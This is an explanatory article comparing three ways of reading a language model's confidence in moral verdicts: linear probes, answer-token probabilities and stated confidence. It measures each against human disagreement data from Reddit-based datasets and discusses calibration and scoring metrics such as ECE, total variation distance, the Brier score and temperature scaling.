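# Probe scores, answer probabilities and stated confidence as measures of human moral disagreement

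## Three ways to read a model's confidence in a moral verdict

People often ask large language models moral questions. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) gives typical examples, such as whether to report a colleague or break a confidence. People disagree about many of these questions, sometimes almost evenly. When a model answers "that was acceptable", researchers can measure its confidence in three ways. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations, look up the probability the model gives to each possible answer, or ask the model how sure it is. The three measurements can differ widely, and it is not obvious which of them, if any, rises and falls with disagreement among people.

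In an invented example, Ruth rents a room in her flat to Tom. Tom lost his job in the spring and paid late three times, but always paid in the end. When he moves out, his next landlord phones Ruth and asks whether he was a good tenant. She says yes and leaves out the late payments. Of 100 people who read the story, 55 call what she did acceptable and 45 call it unacceptable. This division is the human split. A case is contested when a sizeable share of people takes each side.

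Suppose a researcher takes all three readings from one model on Ruth's case. The classifier gives 0.55 for "acceptable", the answer probability for "acceptable" is 0.95, and the model writes 85% when asked how sure it is. The answer probability differs from the human share by 0.40. These numbers are invented, including the 55 people, but a gap that large is plausible. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models with the verdicts people had given on 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum. On the dilemmas that divided people most evenly, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by about 0.34 on average.

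### From a story to a verdict

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme cuts into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every list with information from the surrounding text. The list for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sports meaning, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier. The hidden state is the list of numbers the model holds for a piece of text at a given layer.

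After the last layer, one more step turns the hidden state at the end of the text into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

To write a reply, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again.

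The same architecture can hold two different models, depending on how far its training has gone. In pretraining, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. This produces the base model, which continues text. Given Ruth's story, it might go on with a forum thread in which strangers argue about her. Developers then train it to follow instructions. After that, they collect people's judgments of its answers and train it to produce the kind people prefer, a step known as preference tuning. The result is the tuned model, which the public uses.

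### Taking the readings

The answer probability is the simplest of the three to measure. The researcher gives the model Ruth's story, asks for a single letter, A for acceptable or B for unacceptable, and reads the probabilities before the model has written anything. Single letters or digits are convenient because a word like "unacceptable" may be split into several tokens. Suppose A gets 0.76, B gets 0.04, and the remaining 0.20 goes to tokens that would begin another kind of reply, such as "It" or "Ruth". *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) applies softmax to the candidate tokens alone, which here gives 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.04) = 0.95. A researcher who cannot see the probabilities can ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. Russo and colleagues did this, prompting the model once for every human judgment they had on a dilemma.

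Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports when asked. The prompt in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge* requests an answer and a score from 0 (no belief in the answer) to 10 (full confidence). Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, showed each model its own earlier answer and had it choose among ten phrases running from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. Whatever the prompt's wording, the reply is generated text. The model gives some probability to "85", some to "90" and some to "70", and the software picks one. Nothing in the procedure requires that number to match the 0.95 probability the model gave to the letter A a moment earlier. Stated confidence also concerns only the model's own verdict. To get the model's estimate of how many people would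 side with Ruth, a researcher has to ask a separate question, and the reply to that question is a stated split.

The classifier on the model's internals, called a probe, takes the most work. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), as a tool for seeing what the middle of a neural network holds. For moral verdicts the recipe goes like this. The researcher collects stories that already carry a label, "acceptable" or "unacceptable", runs each one through the model, and saves the hidden state at one chosen layer, often at the last token. On these saved lists of numbers the researcher then fits a linear classifier. The model itself stays as it was. For a new story with hidden state $h$, the probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results up:

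$$s = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

The raw score $s$ is the probe margin. Its sign gives the verdict, and its size shows how far the story lies from the boundary between the two verdicts. Ruth's story gets $s \approx 0.20$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.55 for "acceptable". A story about a man who empties a charity box might get $s = -4$, a probability of about 0.02.

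Researchers mostly have a good reason not to use a more powerful classifier here. A classifier capable of complicated transformations may learn the distinction itself, in which case its success is little evidence about the model. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), which probes hidden states for the ethical frameworks a model draws on, prefers linear probes because they test for information that is explicit in the hidden state.

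The 0.55 is the probe's estimate of the probability that a story like Ruth's is labelled "acceptable", and such labels commonly record the majority verdict. On its face, this is not an estimate that 55% of people would call the story acceptable. The two might coincide on contested cases, since stories that divide people plausibly sit near the probe's decision boundary, but they might not.

### Why one model gives three numbers

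The readings differ partly because each comes from a different stage of the computation. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tracked the gap between the scores for permissive and restrictive verdicts across the layers, using a technique that translates an intermediate hidden state into its last-layer equivalent. In Llama and Qwen models, the gap reached half its final size at 0.6 to 0.9 of the depth, which would be between layers 24 and 36 of a 40-layer model. In Gemma models it emerged late, and in the smallest of them only at the output. A probe on layer 20 would therefore read most of these models before much of the verdict had formed, so a score of 0.55 there is compatible with 0.95 at the end.

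The score of 0.55 may mean that the middle layers represent both sides of the argument, which the last layers then reduce to a verdict. Or it may only mean that the computation is unfinished, in which case the same probe would return something near 0.5 for the man with the charity box.

Work on questions with right answers gives some support to the more hopeful reading. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment by Bürger and colleagues in which the middle layers of small models were best for telling true statements from false ones, with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B after some preprocessing. In later layers, that information was either lost or no longer linearly separable. By contrast, Alain and Bengio found in 2016 that separability rose steadily with depth. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found on factual and reasoning tasks that confidence read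 from hidden states matched actual success best at around layers 16 to 24, and often got worse toward the output. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) combines features of a probe and an answer probability. It applies the model's own output step to every intermediate layer and reads the probabilities there, so it needs no separate classifier.

Stated confidence forms in yet another place. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave the model Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own answers and asked for a confidence rating. They then altered the hidden state at one text position at a time and checked whether the rating changed.

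- Altering the state at the line break just after the answer moved it, most strongly at layers 21 to 25.
- Altering the state at the point where the model is about to write the rating also worked, but later, at layers 30 to 35.
- Altering the state at the position from which the model produces the answer had no effect.

They suggest that the model forms an assessment as a by-product of answering, stores it next to the answer and retrieves it when prompted. If so, the rating does more than restate the answer probability. Consistent with this, six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state after the answer explained 38%. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues reached a compatible view on multiple-choice factual questions, where answer probability and stated confidence each seemed to reflect only part of something richer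 inside the model. Nobody seems to have checked whether a model handles a verdict on Ruth the same way as the answer to a trivia question.

Training is the other part of the explanation. Pretraining scores next-token probabilities, and preference tuning scores whole answers. Neither scores the hidden states in the middle layers, which change only insofar as the change helps the output. A base model that has seen many threads about people like Ruth predicts best by giving each side roughly the weight it has in those threads. People who compare two replies may prefer the one that commits to a verdict, so tuning may move probability onto one answer letter while the middle layers still represent the disagreement. This account could be wrong, because tuning generally changes the parameters of the middle layers too, so the tuned model's hidden states differ from the base model's.

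Some evidence shows that training can change a model's outputs without improving its judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), rewarding a model for the quality of its moral arguments made it commit to verdicts more readily and more stably. It also made the model accept the user's framing more often, and its accuracy fell on a test that asks for the moral of a fable. (The model in effect graded itself, so this training is related to preference tuning but not the same.) *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for their confidence as a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A high figure for Ruth from such a model would carry no information about her. The model's hidden states can still be informative. In *What LLM Forecasters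 Know but Don't Say* (2026), forecasts that a model gave a confidence of 0.93 came true 70% of the time, while the estimates of a probe on its 21st layer stayed close to the observed rate across the whole range.

### What a good reading would be for

Which of the three readings best tracks the human split, staying near the middle where people divide and moving toward the ends where they agree? And does preference tuning damage answer probability and stated confidence more than it damages what a probe can recover? Ruth's case alone can't answer either question, since a broken probe that returned 0.55 for every story would look perfect on it. No known study takes all three readings on the same contested moral cases and scores them against human splits, so the evidence comes from separate studies, some of it on moral dilemmas and much of it on factual quizzes. Even on the quizzes, the ranking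 is uncertain. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites studies that disagree on whether stated confidence or token probability is the better signal, and shows that the answer can change with the method of measurement, even when the model's answers are identical.

Some critics think it is unfair to compare a model with a crowd, because one model is not a population. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which gave models and people the same dilemmas about allocating kidneys, argues in reply that a deployed system meets the same scenario repeatedly, so the comparison should use the spread of its responses. That seems right for answer probability but less convincing for stated confidence, because a person can be quite sure that Ruth did nothing wrong while knowing that nearly half the room disagrees.

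A measure of moral disagreement can help decide when a moral adviser should lay out both sides. In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) wants them by default to take no stance on a question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, to state clearly that slavery is wrong, and to avoid false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to try to represent multiple perspectives where moral consensus is lacking, and treats deliberately vague answers that dodge controversy as a breach of honesty. Both policies depend on telling contested cases from settled ones. A list of topics would be enough to identify euthanasia as contested, but no list will include Ruth's phone call.

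If a reading tracked how divided people are, a developer could, for example, have the model present both sides whenever the reading fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and answer plainly otherwise. With the invented numbers, only the probe would trigger that rule. Under the other two readings, the model would simply tell Ruth "that was fine." That answer may also depend on how she words the question. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* warns that two users who describe identical facts with opposite phrasings may get opposite advice, each stated confidently.

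The methods also differ in who can use them. A probe requires the model's hidden states, which are available to the developer, or to anyone if the weights are published. Most deployed models do not expose even their token probabilities, as Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues point out. If the probe turned out to be the only method that works, OpenAI could build the rule for its own chatbot, but an outside auditor could not. The auditor could still sample the chatbot's verdicts or ask it how sure it is, but would learn little from either about how people are split.

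## Where people split on moral cases, and what the split measures

Datasets with real human splits rely heavily on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict they took part in and strangers comment on who was in the wrong. In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected more than 32,000 of these stories with the commenters' votes. They also paid workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, to compare pairs of actions taken from the stories. Russo and colleagues built their Moral Dilemma Dataset from later posts on the same forum. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) used 135 older posts in an experiment on how people react when they learn that others disagree.

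| Dataset | Who judged | Items | Judgments per item | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scruples, stories | Forum commenters, 2018–2019 | 32,766 | Median of 8 | Who is in the wrong: the author, the other party, everybody or nobody (or "need more info") |
| Scruples, action pairs | Vetted crowd workers | 10,000 | 5, or 10 for pairs held back for evaluation | Which of two actions is less ethical |
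| Moral Dilemma Dataset | Forum commenters, July–December 2024 | 1,618 | 32 on average | Whether the author is at fault, relabelled "acceptable" or "unacceptable" |
| Chen and colleagues | Forum commenters, 2013–2020 | 135 | At least 50, about 406 on average | Whether the author is at fault |

### How a thread becomes a split

Commenters on the forum mark their verdict with a short code, such as NTA for "not the asshole". Lourie and colleagues wrote software that finds these codes in direct replies to a post and counts the votes. In one story, the poster shut the door on a salesperson before he could speak, and all seven commenters took the poster's side. Many other stories divided the commenters. The number of votes varies widely, but a typical story gets eight, so one commenter can move the split by about 12 points. The next section covers the resulting error.

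Russo and colleagues studied how models judge dilemmas posted on Reddit, but a model trained on Reddit might have memorised the threads. They therefore had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each of 22,451 posts without the forum's jargon, asked it three times whether the rewritten post came from the forum, and kept the 7.2% that it never identified as coming from there. Commenters judged the original posts, so if a rewritten post leaves out the detail they argued about, the human split measures disagreement about a slightly different case from the one the models judge.

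Each dilemma has a level of consensus, the share of people on the larger side, which runs from 0.5 to 1. Five bands of equal width hold 323 or 324 dilemmas each. The 648 in the two lowest bands have a minority of roughly 30% or more, which is a good supply of contested cases. But forum posts are unlikely to fall so evenly across the bands without selection, so the set is probably a poor guide to how often people disagree.

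How a study handles the less common votes can change which side has the majority. Russo and colleagues discarded "everybody is wrong" and "nobody is wrong". They report that the votes they kept were 98.6% of the total, but the shares they give for the two remaining verdicts, 63% and 27%, add up to 90%. Chen and colleagues counted "everybody" as a vote against the post's author and "nobody" as a vote for the author. Suppose 100 people vote on a post, and 40 blame the other party, 30 the author, 25 everybody and 5 nobody. Under the first rule 43% find the author at fault, and under the second 55% do.

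The relabelling also changes the question a little. Someone might think that Ruth should have mentioned the late payments but that the landlord had no business asking, and vote that she is not the one in the wrong. The dataset would record that vote as "acceptable".

### Four sources of disagreement

People may disagree about Ruth's case because they hold different values. One respondent cares most about kindness to a man who lost his job, and another thinks she owed the next landlord the truth. The reasons people give suggest that this is common. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in commenters' explanations into 60 groups, and the ten most frequent made up only 35.2% of all mentions, with autonomy the highest at 5.5%. This evidence is indirect, because software extracted the values and two people can cite different values for the same verdict.

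They may also read the facts differently. Two people can agree that it's wrong to deceive a landlord and disagree about whether Ruth did, for example because they make different assumptions about whether he asked about money or whether Tom has found work since. Forum stories come from one party to the conflict and leave a lot out. Commenters can ask for more information, but only 2.1% did so in a sample of the votes that Lourie and colleagues counted, and the rest presumably filled the gaps themselves. An adviser could settle a disagreement about the facts by asking Ruth a question, but no answer she gave would settle a disagreement about values.

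Some of the split comes from careless answers. If a fraction $c$ of respondents pick a verdict at random and the others choose "acceptable" at rate $p$, the observed share is

$$(1-c)\,p + \frac{c}{2}$$

If one respondent in ten picks at random between two answers, a true 95% becomes 90.5% and a true 55% becomes 54.5%. Carelessness therefore makes settled cases look mildly contested but barely changes contested ones. Survey researchers screen for it with attention checks, and Chen and colleagues dropped only 12 of 2,171 completed surveys that way. Forum comments have no such check, and the software that counts votes in them can misread them. When Lourie and colleagues compared its output with human labels, 9% of the votes it had counted against the post's author were mistakes. They screened their crowd workers by how well the workers agreed with one another. This catches people who click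 at random, but it may also exclude careful people with unusual moral views.

The last source is hesitation. A person who can see both sides of Ruth's case may call it acceptable today and unacceptable next week.

A vote count mixes all four, so not every 55–45 split is a clash of values. Most discussion of moral disagreement is about values, which makes this easy to miss.

### A divided population and an unsure person

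Two towns of 100 people could each split 55 to 45 over whether Ruth did anything wrong. In one, 55 people are sure that she didn't and 45 are sure that she did. In the other, everyone is torn and would answer "acceptable" 55% of the time. A single poll can't distinguish the towns, but polling the same people twice can. Nobody in the first town would change their answer, while about half the people in the second would, since the chance that two independent answers differ is $2 \times 0.55 \times 0.45 \approx 0.5$.

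Chen and colleagues ran something close to the repeated poll. They recruited 2,159 adults through Prolific, another crowd platform, and gave each of them two of the 135 dilemmas. Participants gave a verdict, rated their confidence in it, and later answered again. Between the two answers, most of them saw how the forum had divided, how certain each side sounded, or both, while the control group only chose a topic label for the dilemma. The control group's verdicts changed in 34 of 1,070 cases, or 3.2%. This looks far more like the town of firm opinions, though only minutes passed between the two answers and people remember what they have just said.

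The confidence ratings support the same conclusion. The scale had four steps: uncertain, somewhat uncertain, somewhat certain and certain. People chose "certain" in 2,394 of the 4,318 first judgments, or 55%, although the researchers had deliberately included many divisive posts. On 105 of the 135 dilemmas, the minority on Reddit was between 30% and 50%. The 55% covers all the dilemmas, so confidence may well have been lower on the divisive ones. But even if every judgment on the 30 milder dilemmas was "certain", about 43% of the judgments on the others must have been too.

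Comments on the forum show a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate how certain each commenter sounded, and its ratings agreed well with those of experts. When the minority was smaller than about 30%, the majority usually sounded more certain. Closer to an even split, either side could sound more certain. In one example, 48% of commenters blamed the poster. Of those, 88% sounded certain, compared with 65% of the slightly larger opposing group.

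People can split evenly on a case while most of them feel sure of their judgment. A model that perfectly imitated an individual respondent would often express certainty about such a case.

Lourie and colleagues pointed out that a model's probability can be ambiguous. A probability of 0.5 for "acceptable" may be a confident prediction that half of all people would choose that verdict, or a prediction that everyone would agree, with no indication of which verdict they would choose. To separate these possibilities, they had the model output two positive numbers for each case, one per verdict, which together describe how likely each possible split is. The pairs (1, 1) and (50, 50) both average 0.5, but (1, 1) treats every split from 0 to 100% as equally likely, while (50, 50) gives about a 95% chance that the share choosing "acceptable" is between 40% and 60%.

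They tested this on the forum stories with RoBERTa, a small language model of the time. Training on the vote counts in this way lowered its prediction error from 1.043 to 1.027. They estimated that a perfect predictor would score 0.735. The ordinary kind of output did equally well when they trained it on the share of votes for each verdict instead of the majority label. The gain therefore seems to come from including the disagreement in the training data, whichever kind of output is used. It is much less clear whether the model learned to distinguish disagreement among people from its own lack of knowledge.

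### Whose split it is

Russo and colleagues caution that although the Reddit forum has 22 million subscribers, it attracts people who are online, expressive and comfortable sharing personal experiences in public. Commenters also choose which stories to answer. They can read earlier replies first, and the experiment suggests that this could affect their verdicts. Among participants who saw how the forum had divided, 8.9% changed their verdict, compared with 3.2% of the control group. Those in the minority changed their verdict or lost confidence in 27.3% of cases, compared with 7.9% for those in the majority. If commenters react in the same way, threads will drift towards whichever side leads early, and a forum split will look more lopsided than the private opinions behind it.

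The paid participants Chen and colleagues recruited were a different group from the Reddit users: 39% lived in the United States, 24% in South Africa and 12% in the United Kingdom. The published rates allow a rough check of whether the two groups divided alike. The 27.3% and 7.9% combine to an overall 15.9% only if participants were on Reddit's minority side in about 41% of cases. Given how the researchers chose the dilemmas, a group that divided exactly as Reddit had would have been on the minority side in between 23% and 46% of cases. So the two groups may have divided alike on average, but we can infer little from this about any particular dilemma.

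Countries differ as well. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared how people in different countries answered the same opinion questions, none of which were stories like Ruth's. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions of answers, Japan and the United States were 0.26 apart. The language models in the same paper were between 0.33 and 0.57 away from either country, so the gap between the countries was more than half as large as the gap between some models and people. For moral cases, Chen and colleagues point to the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare and found that ethical priorities vary between countries. Answers to everyday stories may vary less than that, or more.

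Suppose 55% of forum commenters answer "acceptable" in Ruth's case, compared with 65% of an American panel and 40% of a Japanese panel. A probe that returns 0.55 matches the forum exactly, but is 10 points too low for the American panel and 15 points too high for the Japanese one. The claim that a model tracks human disagreement therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies which humans. In most of the evidence on everyday dilemmas, they are English-speaking Reddit users who chose to comment.

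### Should a model match the split?

Sorensen and colleagues call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as some chosen population does. Asked about Ruth 100 times, such a model would say "acceptable" about 55 times. They argue that AI systems should reflect the diversity of the people they serve. Preference tuning usually fits the average preference and treats the variation around it as noise, but they see that variation as information worth keeping. If one model advises millions of people and always gives the majority's verdict, a 55–45 split in the population becomes 100–0 in the advice. A distributionally pluralistic model also has practical uses, such as trying out a survey before paying for respondents.

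The majority can be wrong. Chen and colleagues note that pooling many judgments can improve accuracy when people judge independently and bring different perspectives, but that this doesn't establish that a pooled moral judgment is correct. A confident group may just be amplifying a shared error. A model that matched the split in a slaveholding town in 1850 would have defended slavery most of the time.

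Sorensen and colleagues concede that a model of this kind repeats a popular view often, even when the view is harmful. They suggest limiting it to a window of reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive or if a significant part of the population agrees with it, and developers may add further restrictions. This definition lets in the popular answer in the slaveholding town, because a significant part of the population agrees with it. Only an added restriction could exclude that answer, and somebody would have to justify the restriction on grounds other than the vote. Developers already add such restrictions. For example, OpenAI's instruction to state clearly that slavery is wrong doesn't depend on a poll.

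A defender of matching can answer that training on majority labels, the usual alternative, is no better, because it takes verdicts from the same vote and leaves out the minority view. If the majority is wrong about Ruth, the matching model still gives the right answer 45 times out of 100. That seems a fair point against majority labels. It doesn't apply to a developer who chooses verdicts by argument, though that developer has to defend each verdict to the people who disagree.

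Another problem with matching is that chance decides whether Ruth hears that she behaved well or badly. She will probably ask only once, and Russo and colleagues note that users often receive a single reply. Sorensen and colleagues accept that this randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control, such as in customer support. For moral advice, Russo and colleagues suggest one reply that brings the different perspectives together, which doesn't reproduce the split.

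The objections therefore apply mostly to having a model give each verdict as often as people do. They apply much less to testing a probe or an answer probability against the split, which is then treated as a fact about the respondents. Lourie and colleagues make a similar distinction between choosing which norms to build into a system and enabling it to anticipate the norms of the community it works in. They add that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another. That would be true even if a measure matched its own community perfectly.

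## How to score a confidence signal when people disagree

Here are four invented cases, each judged by a very large number of people. A woman leaves a friend's birthday dinner early because her child is ill. A man refuses to lend his sister money because he is saving for a holiday. Ruth leaves out Tom's late payments. A man reads his flatmate's diary and repeats it to friends. For each case, one model gives a probability of "acceptable" in three ways.

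| Case | People who say "acceptable" | Probe | Answer probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Loan | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Ruth | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Diary | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The last column needs converting to a probability of "acceptable". The model wrote that it was 90% sure the diary reader had behaved unacceptably, which counts as 0.10. The probe column contains probabilities, which have to be computed from the probe margins first.

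All three signals point to the majority's answer on every case and differ only in strength. Which one is best therefore depends on how strong a signal should be when people disagree.

### Calibration to the majority

The usual score is expected calibration error, or ECE. A model that is 80% confident should be right about 80% of the time. To check this, researchers take the probability of whichever verdict the model favours, sort the items into bins by that probability, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts:

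$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of items and $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$. The correct answer is clear on a trivia quiz, but on moral cases researchers commonly count the majority verdict as correct.

In the example, accuracy is 1 in every bin, so the error is 1 minus the average confidence. The probe's confidence in its own verdicts is 0.85, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.80, which gives an error of about 0.29, compared with about 0.13 for stated confidence and about 0.03 for answer probability. The probe's error is largest on Ruth's case, where it matches the human share exactly.

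*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) explains the problem using an oracle that outputs the exact human split on every item. The oracle always favours the majority verdict, so its accuracy is 1, but its confidence is below 1 wherever people disagree, which gives it a calibration error. In the example, an exact copy of the human column would have an error of 0.225, far worse than the answer probability's. To improve its score, the oracle would have to exaggerate how much people agree.

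They tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A RoBERTa model trained for the task had an ECE of 0.14, and the oracle had 0.25. These aren't moral judgments, and the dataset's creators chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the oracle would have a lower ECE on a more typical dataset.

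ECE can also favor a model that has learned less about human disagreement. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained one copy of a model on the majority labels of ChaosNLI and another on the full distribution of 100 judgments. The first copy had the better ECE (0.036 against 0.098), but the second was closer to the human distribution on all four measures that used it, with about the same accuracy.

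Calibration to the majority is still a reasonable way to estimate how often the model's verdict will match what most people think. A forecaster certain that most people side with Ruth would be right to say 0.99. But someone who wants to know what share of people side with her needs 0.55, so a single number can't serve both purposes.

The result also depends on how researchers draw the bins, as Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2024) point out in *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*. Averaging within a bin can hide errors too. A signal that gave 0.75 to both the dinner and Ruth would be 0.20 too low on one and 0.20 too high on the other, but these errors would cancel out because the average share for the two cases is 0.75.

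### Scoring each case against the split

Baan and colleagues therefore compare the model with people on each item in three ways: how often people chose each verdict, how the verdicts ranked by popularity, and how divided people were.

For the first they use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all verdicts. With two verdicts it reduces to

$$|p - q|$$

where $p$ is the human share for "acceptable" and $q$ is the model's probability. Russo and colleagues used the same measure on their Reddit dilemmas. Averaged over the four invented cases, it is about 0.06 for the probe, 0.20 for the answer probability and 0.13 for stated confidence. The probe is now best and the answer probability worst. Ruth's case alone accounts for half of the answer probability's total.

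The ranking score is the share of items on which the model ranks the verdicts in order of their popularity among people. On ChaosNLI, which has three possible verdicts, RoBERTa identified the most popular verdict on 74% of items and the full order on 62%. When the only verdicts are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the score is the same as agreement with the majority.

The third measure uses entropy, which for two verdicts is

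$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 at an even split. The entropy difference, $H(q) - H(p)$, is negative when the model's answer probability is further from 0.5 than the human split is. For Ruth, the human entropy is 0.99 and the model's is 0.29, so the difference is about −0.71. Entropy ignores which side is ahead, so a model that gave 0.20 to a case where people gave 0.80 would have a difference of zero.

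Other measures look across a whole set of cases and ask whether the signal is less certain where people are more divided. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, use variance correlation:

$$\text{VarCorr} = \text{Corr}\bigl(p_i(1-p_i),\; q_i(1-q_i)\bigr)$$

The variance $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when people split evenly. A close relative is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each value with its rank. If there are no ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$ among $n$ items, it is

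$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

When there are only two possible verdicts, entropy and variance rank the cases in the same order, because both rise steadily as the split between them gets closer to even.

People disagree most about Ruth, then about the loan, the diary and the dinner. The probe and the answer probability both put the cases in that order, so each has a rank correlation of 1. Stated confidence ties Ruth with the loan and the diary with the dinner, so its rank correlation is 0.89. The answer probability ranks the cases correctly even though its estimates of how much people disagree are far off.

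Ni and colleagues give an example of why measures of distance and measures of order can't replace each other. When the human shares are 0.33 and 0.40, predictions of 0.40 and 0.33 are off by 0.07 on average, while predictions of 0.15 and 0.40 are off by 0.09. The first pair is closer but puts the two cases in the wrong order. A developer who wants a chatbot to present both sides whenever a signal falls between 0.3 and 0.7 needs predictions close to the human shares, while one who wants to send the most divisive tenth of cases to a human reviewer needs only the right order.

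A correlation also depends on the mix of cases. Ni and colleagues didn't calculate a correlation on their subset of highly contested items, because disagreement varied little within it. A high correlation is easier to reach on a set with many settled cases, since a signal can do well just by separating those from the rest.

Some studies use Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two verdicts is $p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) prefers it to ECE, which uses only the model's top probability. The divergence grows very quickly when a model gives almost no probability to a verdict that many people chose, so a few extreme values can dominate an average. If the answer probability for Ruth rose from 0.95 to 0.999, the distance would increase by about 0.05, but the divergence would go from 0.69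 to 2.42.

### When each case has one judgment

Many datasets record only one judgment per case, and $|p - q|$ then goes wrong in the same way as ECE. In Ruth's case, a randomly drawn respondent answers "acceptable" (1) with probability 0.55 and "unacceptable" (0) with probability 0.45. A signal of 0.55 is on average 0.495 away from that answer, while a signal of 0.95 is on average 0.455 away, so the overconfident signal scores better. Baan and colleagues describe their distance as a proper scoring rule, meaning that no report scores better than the true distribution. That holds when the human shares are known, but not when a single vote replaces them.

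Squaring the difference solves this. The result is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If $y$ is one respondent's verdict, its expected value is

$$E\bigl[(y-q)^2\bigr] = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (p-q)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term is zero only when $q = p$, so reporting $p$ gives the best expected score. The second term comes from disagreement among people and doesn't depend on the model, so no signal can remove it.

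For Ruth, the second term, the irreducible part, is 0.2475. The probe's expected score is also 0.2475, and the answer probability's is 0.4075. Over the four cases, the irreducible part averages 0.149, and the total scores average 0.154 for the probe, 0.178 for stated confidence and 0.209 for the answer probability. About 96% of the probe's average score comes from disagreement among people. Someone who sees only the totals might think the three signals are about equally good.

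Papers use the name "Brier score" for two different calculations. Kohli compares the model directly with the human distribution, which leaves out the term for human disagreement, so a perfect model scores zero. Kohli also adds up the squared differences for all the verdicts, which doubles the result when there are two possible verdicts. Brier scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

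### What dividing by one constant can fix

Temperature scaling is the standard repair for an overconfident model. It converts each probability into log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, divides by a constant $T$, and converts back:

$$q_T = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls every probability toward 0.5, and a $T$ below 1 pushes it toward 0 or 1. Researchers choose the $T$ that gives the labels on a separate set of items the highest probability on average. The chosen $T$ depends heavily on which labels they use.

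Suppose researchers fit $T$ to the majority verdicts of the four cases. Each signal already gives the majority verdict the higher probability in every case, so lowering $T$ always raises the probability of the label. The best $T$ would therefore be as close to zero as possible, which would push all three signals to 0 or 1. The probe's mean distance from the human split would rise from 0.06 to 0.225.

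*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves a milder version of this under simplifying assumptions. On contested items where the model gives the majority verdict a higher probability than the share of people who chose it, majority labels push $T$ down, while the full human distribution pushes it up. Fitting to majority labels therefore makes $T$ too low and underestimates disagreement.

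The first test used artificial data with two groups of points whose labels were clear and a third whose labels split 70–30. Fitting a temperature to the majority labels gave 0.62. This cut the calibration error against the majority from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the error against labels drawn from the true split from 6.3% to 9.6%. On small photographs, each labelled by about 51 people, the best temperature for one model was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with the full distribution of labels.

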